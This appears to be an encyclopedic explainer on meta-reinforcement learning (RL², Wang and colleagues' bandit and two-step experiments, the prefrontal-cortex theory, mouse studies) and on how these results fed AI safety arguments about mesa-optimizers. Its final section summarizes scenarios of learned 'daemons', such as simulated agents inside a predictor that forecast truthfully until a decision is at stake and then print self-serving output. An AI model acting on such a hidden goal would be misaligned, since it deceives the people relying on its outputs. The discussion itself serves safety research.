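# Meta-reinforcement learning and the origin of mesa-optimization concerns

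## Background: how a network can learn while its weights stay fixed

In meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), engineers train an agent by trial and error on many related tasks so that it can quickly learn new tasks of the same kind. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) describes this as using a learning method that needs a lot of data to produce one that needs little. In one kind of meta-RL, a neural network acquires the second method through training, without anyone programming it. The network then learns new tasks using its short-term memory, while its weights, the values set during training, stay fixed.

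*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) both reported agents of this kind. Some AI safety researchers later saw these agents as early examples of a trained model that is itself an optimizer, possibly with an objective other than the one it was trained on. Others disagree, and much of the dispute depends on how the agents work.

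### A machine with two levers

Suppose a slot machine has two levers, and each pull yields one coin or nothing. One lever pays 90% of the time and the other pays 10% of the time, with the levers assigned at random before play begins. The player gets 100 pulls. Researchers call this a bandit task, a problem in which someone chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoff rates. Wang and colleagues used several versions, and this is the easy one.

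The agent is whatever picks the levers. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, represented here by the coin. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually given as probabilities ("left with probability 0.7"). The return is the sum of the rewards over some period of play, often discounted so that later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

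An episode is one run of a task from its start to its end. In a maze that would be one walk from the entrance to the target. In the bandit a single pull is already a whole episode, because nothing carries over to the next pull except the machine itself. A trial, in the sense of Duan and colleagues, is a series of episodes on one and the same task, so here it is the full 100 pulls on one machine. (The vocabulary is a mess. Wang and colleagues call the 100 pulls an episode and the single pull a trial, which is nearly the reverse.)

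The agent itself is a neural network, and a network holds two sorts of numbers. Its weights are the strengths of its connections. A training program sets them, and they are the same whatever the input. Its activations are the values that the network computes as an input passes through it, and they change with every input. In a plain feedforward network the activations are gone once the output is out. A recurrent network feeds some of them back into itself at the next step, so they can carry information forward in time. This recurrent memory, or hidden state, follows a rule of the form

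hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁; W)

where h is the memory, a the last lever pulled, r the last payoff and W the weights. The network then turns hₜ into a probability for each lever. W has no time index. Over the 100 pulls only h changes, so anything that the network picks up about this particular machine has to be in h.

### The outer loop and the inner learner

Training works like this. The program draws a machine at random, clears the network's memory and lets the network play its 100 pulls. It does the same with more machines, and then shifts the weights a little in the direction that raises the average return. Then it starts over with new machines. In their first bandit experiment, Wang and colleagues went through 20,000 of them. This slow process is the outer loop, and the quantity that it pushes up is

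J(W) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

Here E is the average over machines and over the random outcomes of play, γ is the discount factor, and the sum runs over the whole trial. A pull that costs a coin can therefore still raise the total if it reveals which lever is the good one, so the outer loop favours weights that gather information early. Beck and colleagues describe a variant that leaves the first few episodes out of the sum, which lets the agent explore in those episodes without lowering its total and encourages more risk-taking.

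The fast process, or inner learner, is the adaptation that takes place in the activations during a trial. According to *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019), a later paper that uses the same method, the outer loop shapes the weights into a learning algorithm that runs in the activations, continues when the weights are frozen, and can have very different properties from the algorithm that produced it. In the bandit task, the outer loop adjusts the weights in small steps over thousands of machines, while the inner learner may change levers after one empty pull.

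During training, the network receives the observed reward as an input, and the outer loop uses the same value to update the weights. After training, the reward serves only as an input.

What survives depends on what has just ended:

| What ends | Task | Recurrent memory | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| An episode (one pull) | Same machine | Carries over | No change |
| A trial (100 pulls) | New machine | Resets | Survive; during training the outer loop adjusts them |
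| Training | New machines, as before | Still changes within each trial and resets after it | Fixed from then on |

The network loses everything in its memory about one machine when the next arrives. The weights can only retain what helps across machines, such as the fact that exactly one of the two levers is good.

Some meta-RL methods do change the network's weights. Beck and colleagues give equal attention to MAML, in which the outer loop looks for a good starting point and the inner loop then changes the policy's weights by an ordinary gradient step. Humans designed this inner learning rule, whereas in memory-based meta-RL nobody specifies the rule, and finding out what it is takes separate work.

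### Why a hidden task calls for memory

Textbook reinforcement learning assumes that the agent's current observation contains everything relevant to choosing an action. The bandit breaks this assumption because the agent can't see which lever is good. A task is partially observable when something relevant is hidden from the agent. Beck and colleagues show that this is true of meta-RL in general. The true state consists of the visible state and the identity of the current task, but the agent receives only the visible state, its own last action and its last reward. It needs the reward as an input because the hidden part includes the rule that determines rewards.

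A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on memory. A policy without memory, and with no other clue such as a pull counter, must pull the left lever with the same probability q every time. Its expected payoff per pull is 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) on machines where left is good, and 0.1q + 0.9(1 − q) on the others. The average of the two is 0.5 for every q. That makes 50 coins in 100 pulls, and no amount of training can improve on it. (A counter would not help either, as the same sum applies to each pull separately.)

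Memory starts to matter at the second pull. Suppose the first pull was on the left and paid. A good lever pays nine times as often as a bad one, so the odds are now 9 to 1 that left is good. An empty pull would have moved the odds by the same factor the other way. Because the levers are mirror images, an empty pull on the right favours left as strongly as a coin from the left does. All the evidence can therefore be summarized by one whole number d, the number of results favouring left minus the number favouring right, and the odds that left is good are 9ᵈ to 1. The best policy pulls left when d is above zero, right when it is below, and either one at zero. It earns about 89.4 coins on average, compared with 90 for a player who knew the good lever from the start.

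The number d is a belief state, which is a summary of past observations that keeps all their information about which task the agent is in. According to the theory of partially observable problems, which Beck and colleagues draw on, an optimal policy can always depend on either the full history or a summary of this kind. Most such summaries are more complicated than d. If the two payoff rates are independent, pulling the left arm gives no information about the right one, and the agent has to use some pulls to explore. Wang and colleagues note that computing the best strategy exactly is intractable for most bandits.

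The inner learner gains speed by using a tally that is only right for machines like those in training. On a machine whose levers pay with probability 0.9 and 0.6, it may pull the 0.6 lever all 100 times, because that lever pays more often than not and d keeps moving in the wrong direction.

The outer loop can produce an inner learner without anyone asking for one. The return over a trial cannot exceed 50 unless the network uses its history, so any successful training will produce a network that does. Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), a post from an AI safety company, lists four conditions for this: inputs that correlate with reward, inputs that correlate with past actions, a memory that lasts, and a distribution of tasks. The post argues that ordinary reinforcement learning usually meets all four, since even a single maze with a random starting position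 is a small distribution of tasks. It concedes that this is somewhat pedantic and blurs the line between learning a task and merely adapting while doing one.

The finished network is one fixed function from histories to actions. "A learning algorithm" and "a good policy for a partially observable task" are both correct descriptions of it. Beck and colleagues make the same point formally when they treat the inner loop and the policy together as a single history-dependent policy. The later dispute starts from this ambiguity, because the two descriptions sound very different to someone worried about what a trained model might be doing.

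### Precursors, 1990 to 2001

The idea that a network can learn without changing its weights is much older than the 2016 agents. In *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, Cotter and Conwell (1990) proved that recurrent networks with fixed weights can approximate the learning algorithms of networks whose weights change. They concluded that a system can show learning behaviour without modifying its connections and, as a demonstration, converted a network that learned by backpropagation (the standard way of computing weight changes from errors) into a fixed-weight one.

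*Meta-Learning with Backpropagation* (Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell, 2001) illustrates how to turn the weight of a single connection into an activation. An ordinary learning rule computes a new weight from the old weight, the input, the output and the error. A recurrent network can approximate that rule, with the old weight circulating in a loop as a signal. A unit that multiplies two signals then replaces the connection. Because the old weight is now an activation, no weight in the enlarged network needs to change.

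This proof showed that such networks exist and how to build one by hand, but left open whether training could find one. Early attempts used evolutionary search, which is impractical for large networks. In *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001) used gradient descent instead, because they viewed a recurrent network with random weights as already a learning machine, though a very bad one.

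At each step, the network received the arguments of some function and had to output the function's value. It also received the correct value for the previous step, but not for the current one, which it could simply have copied. The function changed from sequence to sequence, and the researchers reset the network in between. Errors counted from the first step, so training favoured weights that let the network learn the function quickly. Of the designs they compared, only the LSTM, a recurrent network with gated memory cells, succeeded. Its hardest test used quadratic functions of two variables with six random coefficients. Training took 25,000 passes over sequences from 128 such functions. The trained network, with 5,373 weights, could approximate a new quadratic after 35 examples.

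Younger and colleagues also examined what the memory cells held, which varied with the task. The network for the sixteen Boolean functions of two arguments used a four-neuron binary code that in effect labeled the current function. A network for a family of functions with three parameters stored three continuous values. The network for quadratics generated, among other things, a signal that shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the step number, which the researchers believed gave early errors more influence. This resembles the falling step size in many hand-written learning rules. Learning in activations can apparently range from choosing an entry from a short list to something like a real estimation procedure, and one could not tell which a network was doing from its error curves alone.

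All of this was supervised learning, and the network received the right answer one step late. A bandit player is never told the right answer. Each pull shows how the chosen lever did and, in general, nothing about the other one, so the player's own choices determine what evidence comes in. The 2016 papers applied the method to this setting, and it has since spread beyond recurrent networks. Kirsch (2025), in *Automating AI Research*, a doctoral thesis on learned learning algorithms, treats in-context learning in large language models as the same mechanism, with a memory that grows with the length of the input.

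### Is it an optimizer, and what does it pursue?

Kirsch requires only that the predictions of an in-context supervised learning algorithm improve as examples accumulate. The tally for the two-lever machine meets a similar standard, since its choices improve with more pulls. The safety argument is specifically about mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that themselves search for options that score well on an objective represented inside them. The tally earns 89.4 coins without searching, just by adding, subtracting and comparing with zero. A high return on new machines is therefore poor evidence that a network contains such an optimizer. Conjecture counts inner learners as learned optimization but worries only about agents that search or plan, and it considers the evidence that inner learners will develop into such agents weak.

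A network's record on ordinary machines also doesn't show what its inner learner pursues, if it pursues anything, because in training the coins from the machine, the number on the reward input and the return that the outer loop maximizes all rise and fall together. Suppose someone reverses the input after training, so that it reads 1 for an empty pull and 0 for a coin. A network that runs the tally will now settle on the worse lever and stay there. It may have been pursuing the number on its input all along, it may be pursuing coins but receiving false reports of them, or it may be following a rule and pursuing nothing.

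## 2016 to 2018: recurrent agents that learned to learn from reward

The two-lever machine is small enough to solve on paper. In November 2016, Duan and colleagues (Berkeley and OpenAI) and Wang and colleagues (DeepMind) separately reported results on harder tasks, from bandits with 50 arms to mazes the agent sees only as images. Both groups compared their trained networks with human-designed learning algorithms. Duan and colleagues mostly used tasks with little pattern to exploit, where general-purpose algorithms do well. Wang and colleagues were more interested in tasks that share some regularity, because an inner learner can use that regularity to learn a shortcut that a general algorithm lacks.

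### RL² step by step

At every step, the RL² network receives the current observation, its own last action, the reward for that action, and a flag that is 1 when an episode has just ended and 0 otherwise. In a maze, the flag indicates that the sudden change of scene was a return to the start. The network combines these inputs with its memory and outputs a probability for each action, and the program samples the next action from those probabilities.

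As with the slot machines, the program clears the memory only between trials. Duan and colleagues also tried clearing part of the memory after every episode, but this did not improve the results.

The outer loop again optimizes the return over the whole trial. In a maze that the agent walks twice, this rewards the agent for remembering the target's location after reaching it, and may also reward a detour on the first walk that shortens the second. Training would give the agent no reason to remember the location if only the current walk counted.

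For the outer loop, Duan and colleagues used an off-the-shelf algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO). TRPO lets the network play many trials, estimates whether the return after each action was better or worse than expected, and shifts the weights to make the better actions more likely. It limits how far the action probabilities can move in one update, since a large step can ruin a working policy. The algorithm contains no explicit instructions for the network to explore or learn. The network's memory had 256 gated units, similar to those of an LSTM. For the bandits, training took up to 1,000 updates with a batch size of 250,000, while the resulting inner learner had only 10 to 500 pulls to work with.

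### Bandits with up to 50 arms

In the bandit experiments, each arm gave a reward of 1 or 0, and the program drew each arm's probability of giving 1 independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The main baselines were three well-known algorithms.

Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over the payoff rate of every arm. Before each pull it draws one random rate from each distribution and takes the arm with the highest draw, so an arm that it knows little about sometimes wins and gets a try. UCB1 scores each arm by its average payoff plus a bonus for uncertainty:

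score of arm i = (average payoff of i) + c √(2 log t / Tᵢ)

where t is the number of pulls so far, Tᵢ the number on arm i, and c a constant that the user sets. The Gittins index is also one number per arm, but it includes the exact value of what further pulls might reveal. Always taking the arm with the highest index is optimal if the arms are independent and play goes on forever with discounted payoffs. The indices are hard to compute, so Duan and colleagues used the best of several approximations. They also gave Thompson sampling and Gittins the true distribution of payoff rates, and tuned the free settings of every rival for each size of task. These were strong opponents.

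The table gives the average number of coins over 1,000 new machines.

| Pulls | Arms | Random | Thompson | UCB1 | Gittins | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 5 | 49.9 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 500 | 5 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

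RL² matches the best algorithms in games of up to 100 pulls. It can slightly outscore Gittins because these games end, while the guarantee for Gittins applies to games that never end. But the 10-pull games are a weak test of exploration, since a greedy rule that always takes the arm with the best record so far earns 6.6 coins with five arms. The long games are a better test. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the greedy rule earns 402.8 coins, about 36 fewer than RL², so the network had learned some useful way to explore, although it earned 25 fewer than Gittins.

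Duan and colleagues then asked whether the network was too weak to do better or whether training had failed to find a better solution. They trained the same kind of network by supervised learning to imitate the choices of the Gittins algorithm, and it did as well as Gittins on new machines. The architecture could therefore implement a better inner learner than reinforcement learning had found, and they concluded that the outer loop was the bottleneck.

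The discount factor may also have contributed, although the paper doesn't raise this possibility. Training used a factor of 0.99, so a coin 200 pulls in the future counted for about 13% of an immediate one, whereas the scores in the table include every coin at full value. Discounting would therefore make sorting through 50 arms seem less worthwhile. Whatever the cause, the outer loop can produce an inner learner that falls well short of the best policy the weights could express.

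### Random worlds and mazes

In a bandit the agent's choices don't change its situation, so Duan and colleagues also generated random worlds with 10 states and 5 actions, in which each action led to a random next state and gave a noisy reward. An episode lasted 10 steps and always began in the same state. They compared their agent with algorithms that estimate how the world works and then plan, including PSRL, which extends Thompson sampling to such worlds.

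With 10 episodes per world, RL² earned 156.2, against 150.2 for the best rival and 138.1 for PSRL. Its lead was gone by 75 episodes, and at 100 it earned 1,913.7 against 1,973.9 for an optimistic variant of PSRL. Ten episodes allow only 100 steps, too few to learn the payoff and consequences of each of a world's 50 combinations of state and action. Duan and colleagues think their network stopped exploring sooner than the other algorithms did because training had rewarded it for doing well in exactly that many steps, which could explain its early lead.

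The last test was a maze seen through first-person images. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the target and lost 0.04 for each step and 0.001 for hitting a wall. It trained on 1,000 small mazes, with two episodes in each. On 1,000 new mazes of the same size, successful first episodes averaged 52.4 steps and second episodes 39.1, and the second episode was at least as short as the first in 91.7% of mazes. When the agent got five episodes instead of two, the later ones took about 43 steps, so it kept most of what it had learned for longer than training had required. In mazes larger than those used in training, the average still fell from 180.1 to 151.8 steps, but the second episode was at least as short as the first in only 71.4% of them.

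The agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched for it again. Results varied greatly with the random starting weights, and these figures come from the best run.

### A learned algorithm with the weights frozen

Wang and colleagues used a small LSTM of 48 units for their bandits. Its inputs were the last action, the last reward and the number of the current pull. Their outer loop was a method called advantage actor-critic (A2C), in which the network has two outputs, one for the action probabilities and one for V, an estimate of the return still to come. After some play, the program changes the weights in proportion to

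(Rₜ − Vₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ)

where Rₜ is the return that followed action aₜ, and π(aₜ) is the probability that the network had given to that action. If the return beat the estimate, the action becomes more likely in similar circumstances. Further terms train V itself and encourage random choices, and in the bandit experiments the encouragement faded to zero by the end of training. A2C is a model-free method, which means that it never predicts where an action will lead. It only reinforces actions that turned out well.

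The first task was a two-armed bandit with independent payoff rates. After training, Wang and colleagues set the learning rate to zero and let the network play 300 new machines. They measured its regret, the expected payoff lost by pulling the worse arm:

R_T = Σₜ (μ* − μ(aₜ))

where μ* is the payoff rate of the best arm and μ(aₜ) that of the arm pulled. On a machine with rates 0.9 and 0.1, every wrong pull adds 0.8. The network's regret was lower than that of Thompson sampling and UCB, and higher than that of Gittins. When they trained a network without the reward input, its performance stayed at chance.

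These two checks establish that the inner learner exists. The weights could not change during the test, so the improvement from pull to pull must have come from the activations, and it depended on the observed reward. The checks are weaker evidence of how reliably training produces such a learner. The published curves average the best five of 100 runs with randomly chosen settings. Wang and colleagues picked the five on half of the test machines and scored them on the other half. This guards against lucky scores, but the curves still show only what well-tuned runs achieve.

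### How the inner learner differs from the outer loop

The outer loop for all these networks was the same general-purpose A2C. What it produced depended on the tasks.

In one group of experiments the two payoff rates always added up to 1, as they do on the 0.9 and 0.1 machine. The other versions in this group used rates of 0.75 and 0.25 (medium), 0.6 and 0.4 (hard), or a first rate drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. When tested on linked arms, networks trained on them performed about as well as the Gittins index and better than networks trained on independent arms, because they treated a coin from one lever as evidence against the other. They did worse on independent arms, where that habit misled them.

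Networks trained on the easy or medium version also did well on the hard one, sometimes marginally better than networks trained on the hard version itself. The tally d from the two-lever machine is the best rule on all four versions, because the lever with more evidence in its favour is the better bet whether each pull shifts the odds by a factor of 9 or of 1.5. A network that learns this rule on easy machines can therefore use it on hard ones. Networks trained on the hard version transferred poorly. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be because the hard version is difficult to learn from, which seems right, since the ideal rule is the same and only the noise differs.

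Another bandit had eleven arms and only five pulls. One of the first ten arms paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid at most 1, but the amount revealed which arm paid 5. For example, a payoff of 0.2 meant the second arm. Pulling the eleventh arm first gives less immediate reward, since it pays 0.55 on average and a random pull among the other ten pays 1.4. But the player can then collect 5 on each of the remaining four pulls, for an average total of 20.55, compared with 11 for a player who tries the ordinary arms one by one.

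The network learned to pull the eleventh arm once and then go straight to the target. Thompson sampling can't do this even with full knowledge of how the machine works, because it always pulls the arm that would be best if its current guess were true, and the eleventh arm is never best. The outer loop explores by random variation, but it produced an inner learner that deliberately gives up reward for information, in the sense that it reliably does so on the one pull where this is useful.

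The speed of learning differed too. In a bandit whose payoff rates kept changing, quickly in some trials and slowly in others, Wang and colleagues described the network's choices with the Rescorla-Wagner rule from animal psychology:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (payoff − old estimate)

Here α is the learning rate. At 0.5, the latest payoff counts as much as all earlier ones together. The rule fitted the network better when α could vary between trials, and the fitted α was higher when payoffs changed quickly and old payoffs became uninformative sooner. The network also earned more than the same rule with the best fixed α. Adding a term for choices that the rule couldn't explain improved the fit further, so the network was not running exactly this rule.

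Wang and colleagues write that the result "emerges naturally from the setup rather than being specially engineered". Matthew Botvinick, the paper's last author, returned to this point in a 2020 interview that safety researchers went on to debate. They also reinterpret as meta-learning the behavior of a maze-navigating agent trained by Mirowski and colleagues, who had not described it that way. The agent needed about 100 steps to find the maze's moving goal for the first time and about 30 on later visits, and a network without memory showed no such drop. Wang and colleagues consider it almost certain that any network with memory, trained by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks, will show some learning of this kind.

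### The two-step task

One experiment seemed to show a larger difference between the two levels, with a model-free outer loop producing an inner learner that plans. It used the two-step task, which neuroscientists designed to test whether people and animals choose by habit or by planning.

In this example, an agent chooses one of two doors in each episode and visits the room it leads to. The left door leads to the red room 75% of the time and to the blue room otherwise, and the right door's probabilities are reversed. One room gives a coin on 90% of visits and the other on 10%. The door probabilities are the same in every task, but the room that gives coins more often changes at random from trial to trial. The agent keeps its memory over the ten episodes of a trial.

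Suppose the agent takes the right door, lands in the red room against the odds, and finds a coin. A model-free learner associates the coin with the action that came before it, so it becomes more likely to take the right door again. A model-based learner takes into account where each door usually leads. The coin is evidence that the red room is the rich one, and the left door usually leads there. If the red room is rich, the left door yields 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 coins on average and the right door yields 0.30, so the learner should switch to the left door.

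The two kinds of learner differ only after an uncommon transition:

| What just happened | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, coin | Tends to repeat | Tends to repeat |
| Uncommon transition, coin | Tends to repeat | Tends to switch |
| Common transition, no coin | Tends to switch | Tends to switch |
| Uncommon transition, no coin | Tends to switch | Tends to repeat |

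Researchers therefore measure how often a subject repeats its first choice in each of the four cases. Wang and colleagues' network showed the model-based pattern with its weights frozen. On the usual reading of the task, this means the network had learned to predict the consequences of its actions, even though the method that trained it never does so.

Wang and colleagues doubted this reading. They cited Akam, Costa and Dayan, who had shown in 2015 that a model-free system produces the same pattern if it represents its situation suitably, and they suspected their network worked this way.

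A simple tally, e, could produce this behavior. It goes up by one for every coin in the red room and every empty visit to the blue room, and down by one for every empty visit to the red room and every coin in the blue room. The rule is to take the left door when e is above zero and the right door when it is below. Starting from zero, this rule gives every entry in the model-based column, and it is the best possible rule for the task. It uses the same tally as the two-lever machine, with rooms in place of levers, and never simulates opening a door. The step from "the red room is rich" to "take the left door" was correct in every training task, so the outer loop could fix it in the weights.

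One could still call this model-based, since the weights reflect how the doors work, but it doesn't involve searching through possible actions and their outcomes. That search is what matters for whether a trained network is an optimizer.

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and several other DeepMind co-authors returned to the task with a more detailed analysis. They changed the payoff probabilities from time to time and measured how the outcomes of the last five episodes influenced the network's next choice. The network behaved much like the rats in a 2017 study of the task by Miller, Botvinick and Brody. Wang and colleagues concluded that this pattern ruled out one alternative, model-free mechanism. The pattern does exclude a rule that uses only the latest outcome, because older outcomes also mattered, but it doesn't exclude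 a running tally that gradually discounts older outcomes, since several past episodes would still influence the next choice.

They also examined the network's reward prediction error, which is the reward received plus the new estimate of future reward, minus the earlier estimate. In one trained network, a model-based algorithm's errors explained 89% of the variance in the network's errors, while a model-free algorithm's errors explained almost none. This shows that the estimate V reflected which room was currently rich, though a network that kept a tally in its memory could also produce such an estimate.

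### A theory of the prefrontal cortex

The 2018 paper is mainly about brains. In the standard account, dopamine carries a reward prediction error, which builds habits by strengthening or weakening connections between neurons. Two sets of observations fitted this account badly. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, track recent choices, rewards and values, as though a second learning system were at work there. The dopamine signal also reflects knowledge of a task's structure that simple habit learning shouldn't have.

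Wang and colleagues propose that the first system trains the second. Dopamine is the outer loop: it slowly adjusts the connections of the prefrontal network over many tasks. The inner learner is the activity of that network, which adapts within a task. They name three conditions which, when they occur together, are meant to be sufficient for this:

- The prefrontal cortex, with the deeper structures connected to it, forms a recurrent network whose inputs include recent actions and rewards.
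- A model-free process driven by prediction errors adjusts the connections.
- The environment presents a series of related tasks.

Much the same list appears in Conjecture's later argument that reinforcement learning usually produces inner learners.

"Sufficient" is a strong word for what the simulations show. Under these conditions, an inner learner is possible and rewarded, but the outer loop can still fail to find a good one. One simulation copied a 1949 experiment in which the psychologist Harry Harlow repeatedly offered monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. After six choices, he replaced both objects with new ones. Experienced monkeys needed only one choice to learn which object in a new pair hid the food. Wang and colleagues replaced the objects with pictures on a simulated screen, and trained networks also learned each new pair from one choice. But only 14 of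 their 50 networks reached the maximum score, and the published learning curve averages those 14. In the 2016 version of the experiment, at most 43% of runs reached maximum performance.

Each of the other simulations was based on a laboratory finding. One used a task in which monkeys had chosen between two targets with changing payoffs. After training on it, the network divided its choices much as the monkeys had, and individual units carried information about the last action, the last reward and the current value, as neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex do. On a task that alternated between stable and volatile periods, the network, like human players, learned faster in the volatile ones. Wang and colleagues stress that these learning rates were orders of magnitude above the outer loop's rate of 0.00005. The comparison is loose, because the outer rate scales changes to weights and the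 inner rate describes changes to an estimated payoff. The inner rate's rise and fall with the volatility of the task is better evidence that the two loops learn in different ways.

Another simulation examined what a subject can infer without direct experience. In the original experiment, a monkey got juice from either the left or the right target, and the rewarded side occasionally switched. After the monkey discovered that one target had changed, its dopamine response to the other changed too, before it had tried that target again. Habit learning that stores a separate value for each target can't explain this, because the untried target's value would be out of date. The trained network's prediction errors changed in the same way. Its memory had one pattern of activity when the left target was rewarded and another when the right was, and it moved between them right after a switch.

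The last simulation interfered with the reward signal. In earlier experiments, blocking dopamine in rats when a certain lever delivered food reduced their preference for that lever, and triggering dopamine when a lever delivered nothing increased their preference for it. The usual explanation is that the false signal altered the connections. Wang and colleagues built a variant of their network that takes the prediction error as an input instead of the reward, then raised or lowered that input while keeping the weights frozen. The network's preferences shifted in the same way as the rats'.

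In the simulation, a false input changed behaviour without any training on it. This is a milder version of the reversed coin signal on the two-lever machine, and it is equally unclear here what, if anything, the inner learner pursues.

Wang and colleagues aimed for qualitative resemblance to the animal data and fitted no parameters to it. Most of their simulations treat the whole prefrontal cortex as a single network without specialized regions. Their theory is testable because it predicts that disrupting dopamine early in training should prevent model-based behaviour from developing, and that disabling the prefrontal cortex should remove the traces of task knowledge from the dopamine signal.

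### Separating the two levels in mice

Researchers can freeze the weights of an artificial neural network and test what it can still do. In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) came close to doing this in living animals. They studied the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex where neurons signal value.

Their mice chose between two spouts by licking left or right. One spout was more likely than the other to be loaded with water (60% against 10%, for instance), and these probabilities changed without warning every 60 to 80 choices. Over weeks of training, the mice got better at following recent rewards. Recurrent networks trained with A2C on the same task improved in a similar way, and their weights stayed fixed during each session of 500 choices.

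To block the outer level, Hattori and colleagues gave neurons in this region a protein that, under light, inhibits an enzyme needed for strengthening connections. They switched on the light in five mice for three seconds after every choice throughout 30 training sessions. These mice learned the task more slowly than five control mice. Another five mice first learned the task undisturbed and then received the light in every other session. Their performance did not detectably change as they adjusted from one choice to the next.

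Silencing the activity itself had the opposite effect on expert mice. When light shut down the region before about 13% of choices, past rewards largely stopped influencing those choices, and each mouse fell back on its own preference for one side. The influence of past rewards had mostly returned by the next choice.

This is good evidence that slow changes in connections and fast changes in activity play separate roles in the same brain area, and *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) cites it as support for the meta-RL theory. But the groups were small, and the key result in experts is the absence of an effect. Hattori and colleagues also acknowledge that other kinds of plasticity, which the protein doesn't block, may contribute to fast learning.

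The mice and the networks also ended up with different strategies. A loaded spout stayed loaded until the mouse licked it, so a side became more likely to hold a reward the longer it went unvisited. The networks learned to exploit this by alternating between the sides, but the mice did not. Two systems can therefore both learn at a slow and a fast level but run different algorithms at the fast one.

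### What the activations reveal

Several of these studies examined the networks' internals as well as their choices, mostly by testing whether some quantity could be read from the activations. In the volatile task, 37% of the units tracked how quickly payoffs were changing. Hattori and colleagues could recover the estimated values of both options from their networks, and silencing 30% of the units just before a choice made the networks rely less on past rewards.

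Such findings show that the memory holds useful information and that behaviour depends on the memory, but they don't show how the network uses a particular quantity. Value is especially hard to interpret because A2C trains the network to output a value estimate, V. The memory has to contain the information needed to compute V, even if the action probabilities don't depend on that information. The program uses V only to compute weight updates, so it no longer needs V once the weights are frozen. Finding a value estimate in the activations of an actor-critic network is therefore weak evidence that the network chooses its actions by comparing values.

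Behaviour on familiar tasks can't distinguish a tally from a planner either, because both make the same choices in the two-step task of 2016 as long as the doors work as they did in training. Swapping the doors during the test would help to tell them apart. The tally would keep sending the agent to the wrong room, while a network that tracks where its actions lead and plans accordingly could adapt. That ability would have been useless in training, where the doors never changed, so there is little reason to expect it in this network.

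More varied tasks might produce planning. Wang and colleagues point to earlier work in which recurrent networks trained on random mazes came to approximate dynamic programming, a standard way of computing the best route. They expect inner learners in varied but still structured environments to fall somewhere between model-free and model-based methods. Other researchers have since built planning into the network. The neuroscience introduction describes an extension of the 2018 network in which a learned model of the environment supplies imagined experience, and the recurrent dynamics use that experience to update the policy.

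Another approach is to work out what an ideal inner learner would compute and compare the network with that. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* mentions a formal connection to Bayesian inference, in which training gives the network a prior over tasks. But a Bayesian description specifies which choices are best given the evidence, and a network could produce those choices through many different computations, with or without a search.

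## 2016 to 2019: how the results entered the argument about learned optimization

The idea that one optimizer can produce another with different goals is older than the 2016 agents. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons*, the computer scientist Wei Dai raised a similar idea on 31 December 2003, in a thread titled "'friendly' humans?" on a mailing list about advanced technology. The best-known statement of the argument came out in June 2019 and cites both meta-RL papers, but most of its parts came from other sources.

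### Daemons

The entry *Optimization daemons* on Arbital, an explanatory website that alignment researchers used, starts from the claim that a system under heavy optimization pressure can itself become an optimizer. The standard example is natural selection, which favoured DNA that made more copies of itself. Some of that DNA came to specify brains that could plan. The goals of those brains at first correlated well with reproduction, but some people now decide not to have children. The entry calls an optimizer that arises this way a daemon. The fear was that optimization by a powerful AI system would produce daemons that break its alignment.

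The wiki dates the entry to "probably" 2016, so it may be slightly older or newer than the meta-RL papers of that November. The order hardly matters, because the entry's main example comes from biology.

Christiano, an alignment researcher, reached a similar worry from the theory of prediction. In a 2016 post he considered a predictor that uses the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior. The predictor considers every computer program that could have printed the data so far, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. In his scenario, people feed the predictor the signal from a camera and base important decisions on its forecasts. Some short programs simulate entire worlds, which can have intelligent inhabitants. These inhabitants might work out that someone is using their program's output as a forecast. They could then print correct bits for a long time and, when a decision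 depends on the next bit, print the one that suits them.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* credits this argument to Christiano and develops it at greater length. Critics reply that such programs would hold only a small part of the total weight. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* assumes the danger is real and looks for remedies. It imagines a person who thinks for a year in a sealed room and then sends out the result. A good predictor could deliver that result without the wait, so someone might want to use one despite the danger.

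In February 2017 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published two posts on daemons. *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, which mostly restates comments by Christiano, describes an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can think about rockets, or it can simulate an alien civilization and ask the aliens for a design. The aliens' rocket might reach Neptune but carry robots that serve the aliens. Taylor concluded that an idealized agent should be able to avoid this problem. A commenter on her second post, *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system*, doubted that well-built minds develop sophisticated daemons at all, because the brain's visual system, for example, never seems to attempt a takeover.

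Christiano's *Open question* asks whether daemons can survive in the smallest possible circuit for a task. Suppose the circuit contains a daemon that reasons about whether to predict well and decides that it should. Replacing that reasoning with the answer "yes" would make the circuit smaller, so the original wasn't the smallest. He found this intuition appealing but had no proof. *Embedded Agency*, a survey from February 2019, lists obstacles to a theory of good reasoning, including the related one that an agent consists of parts that can work against each other.

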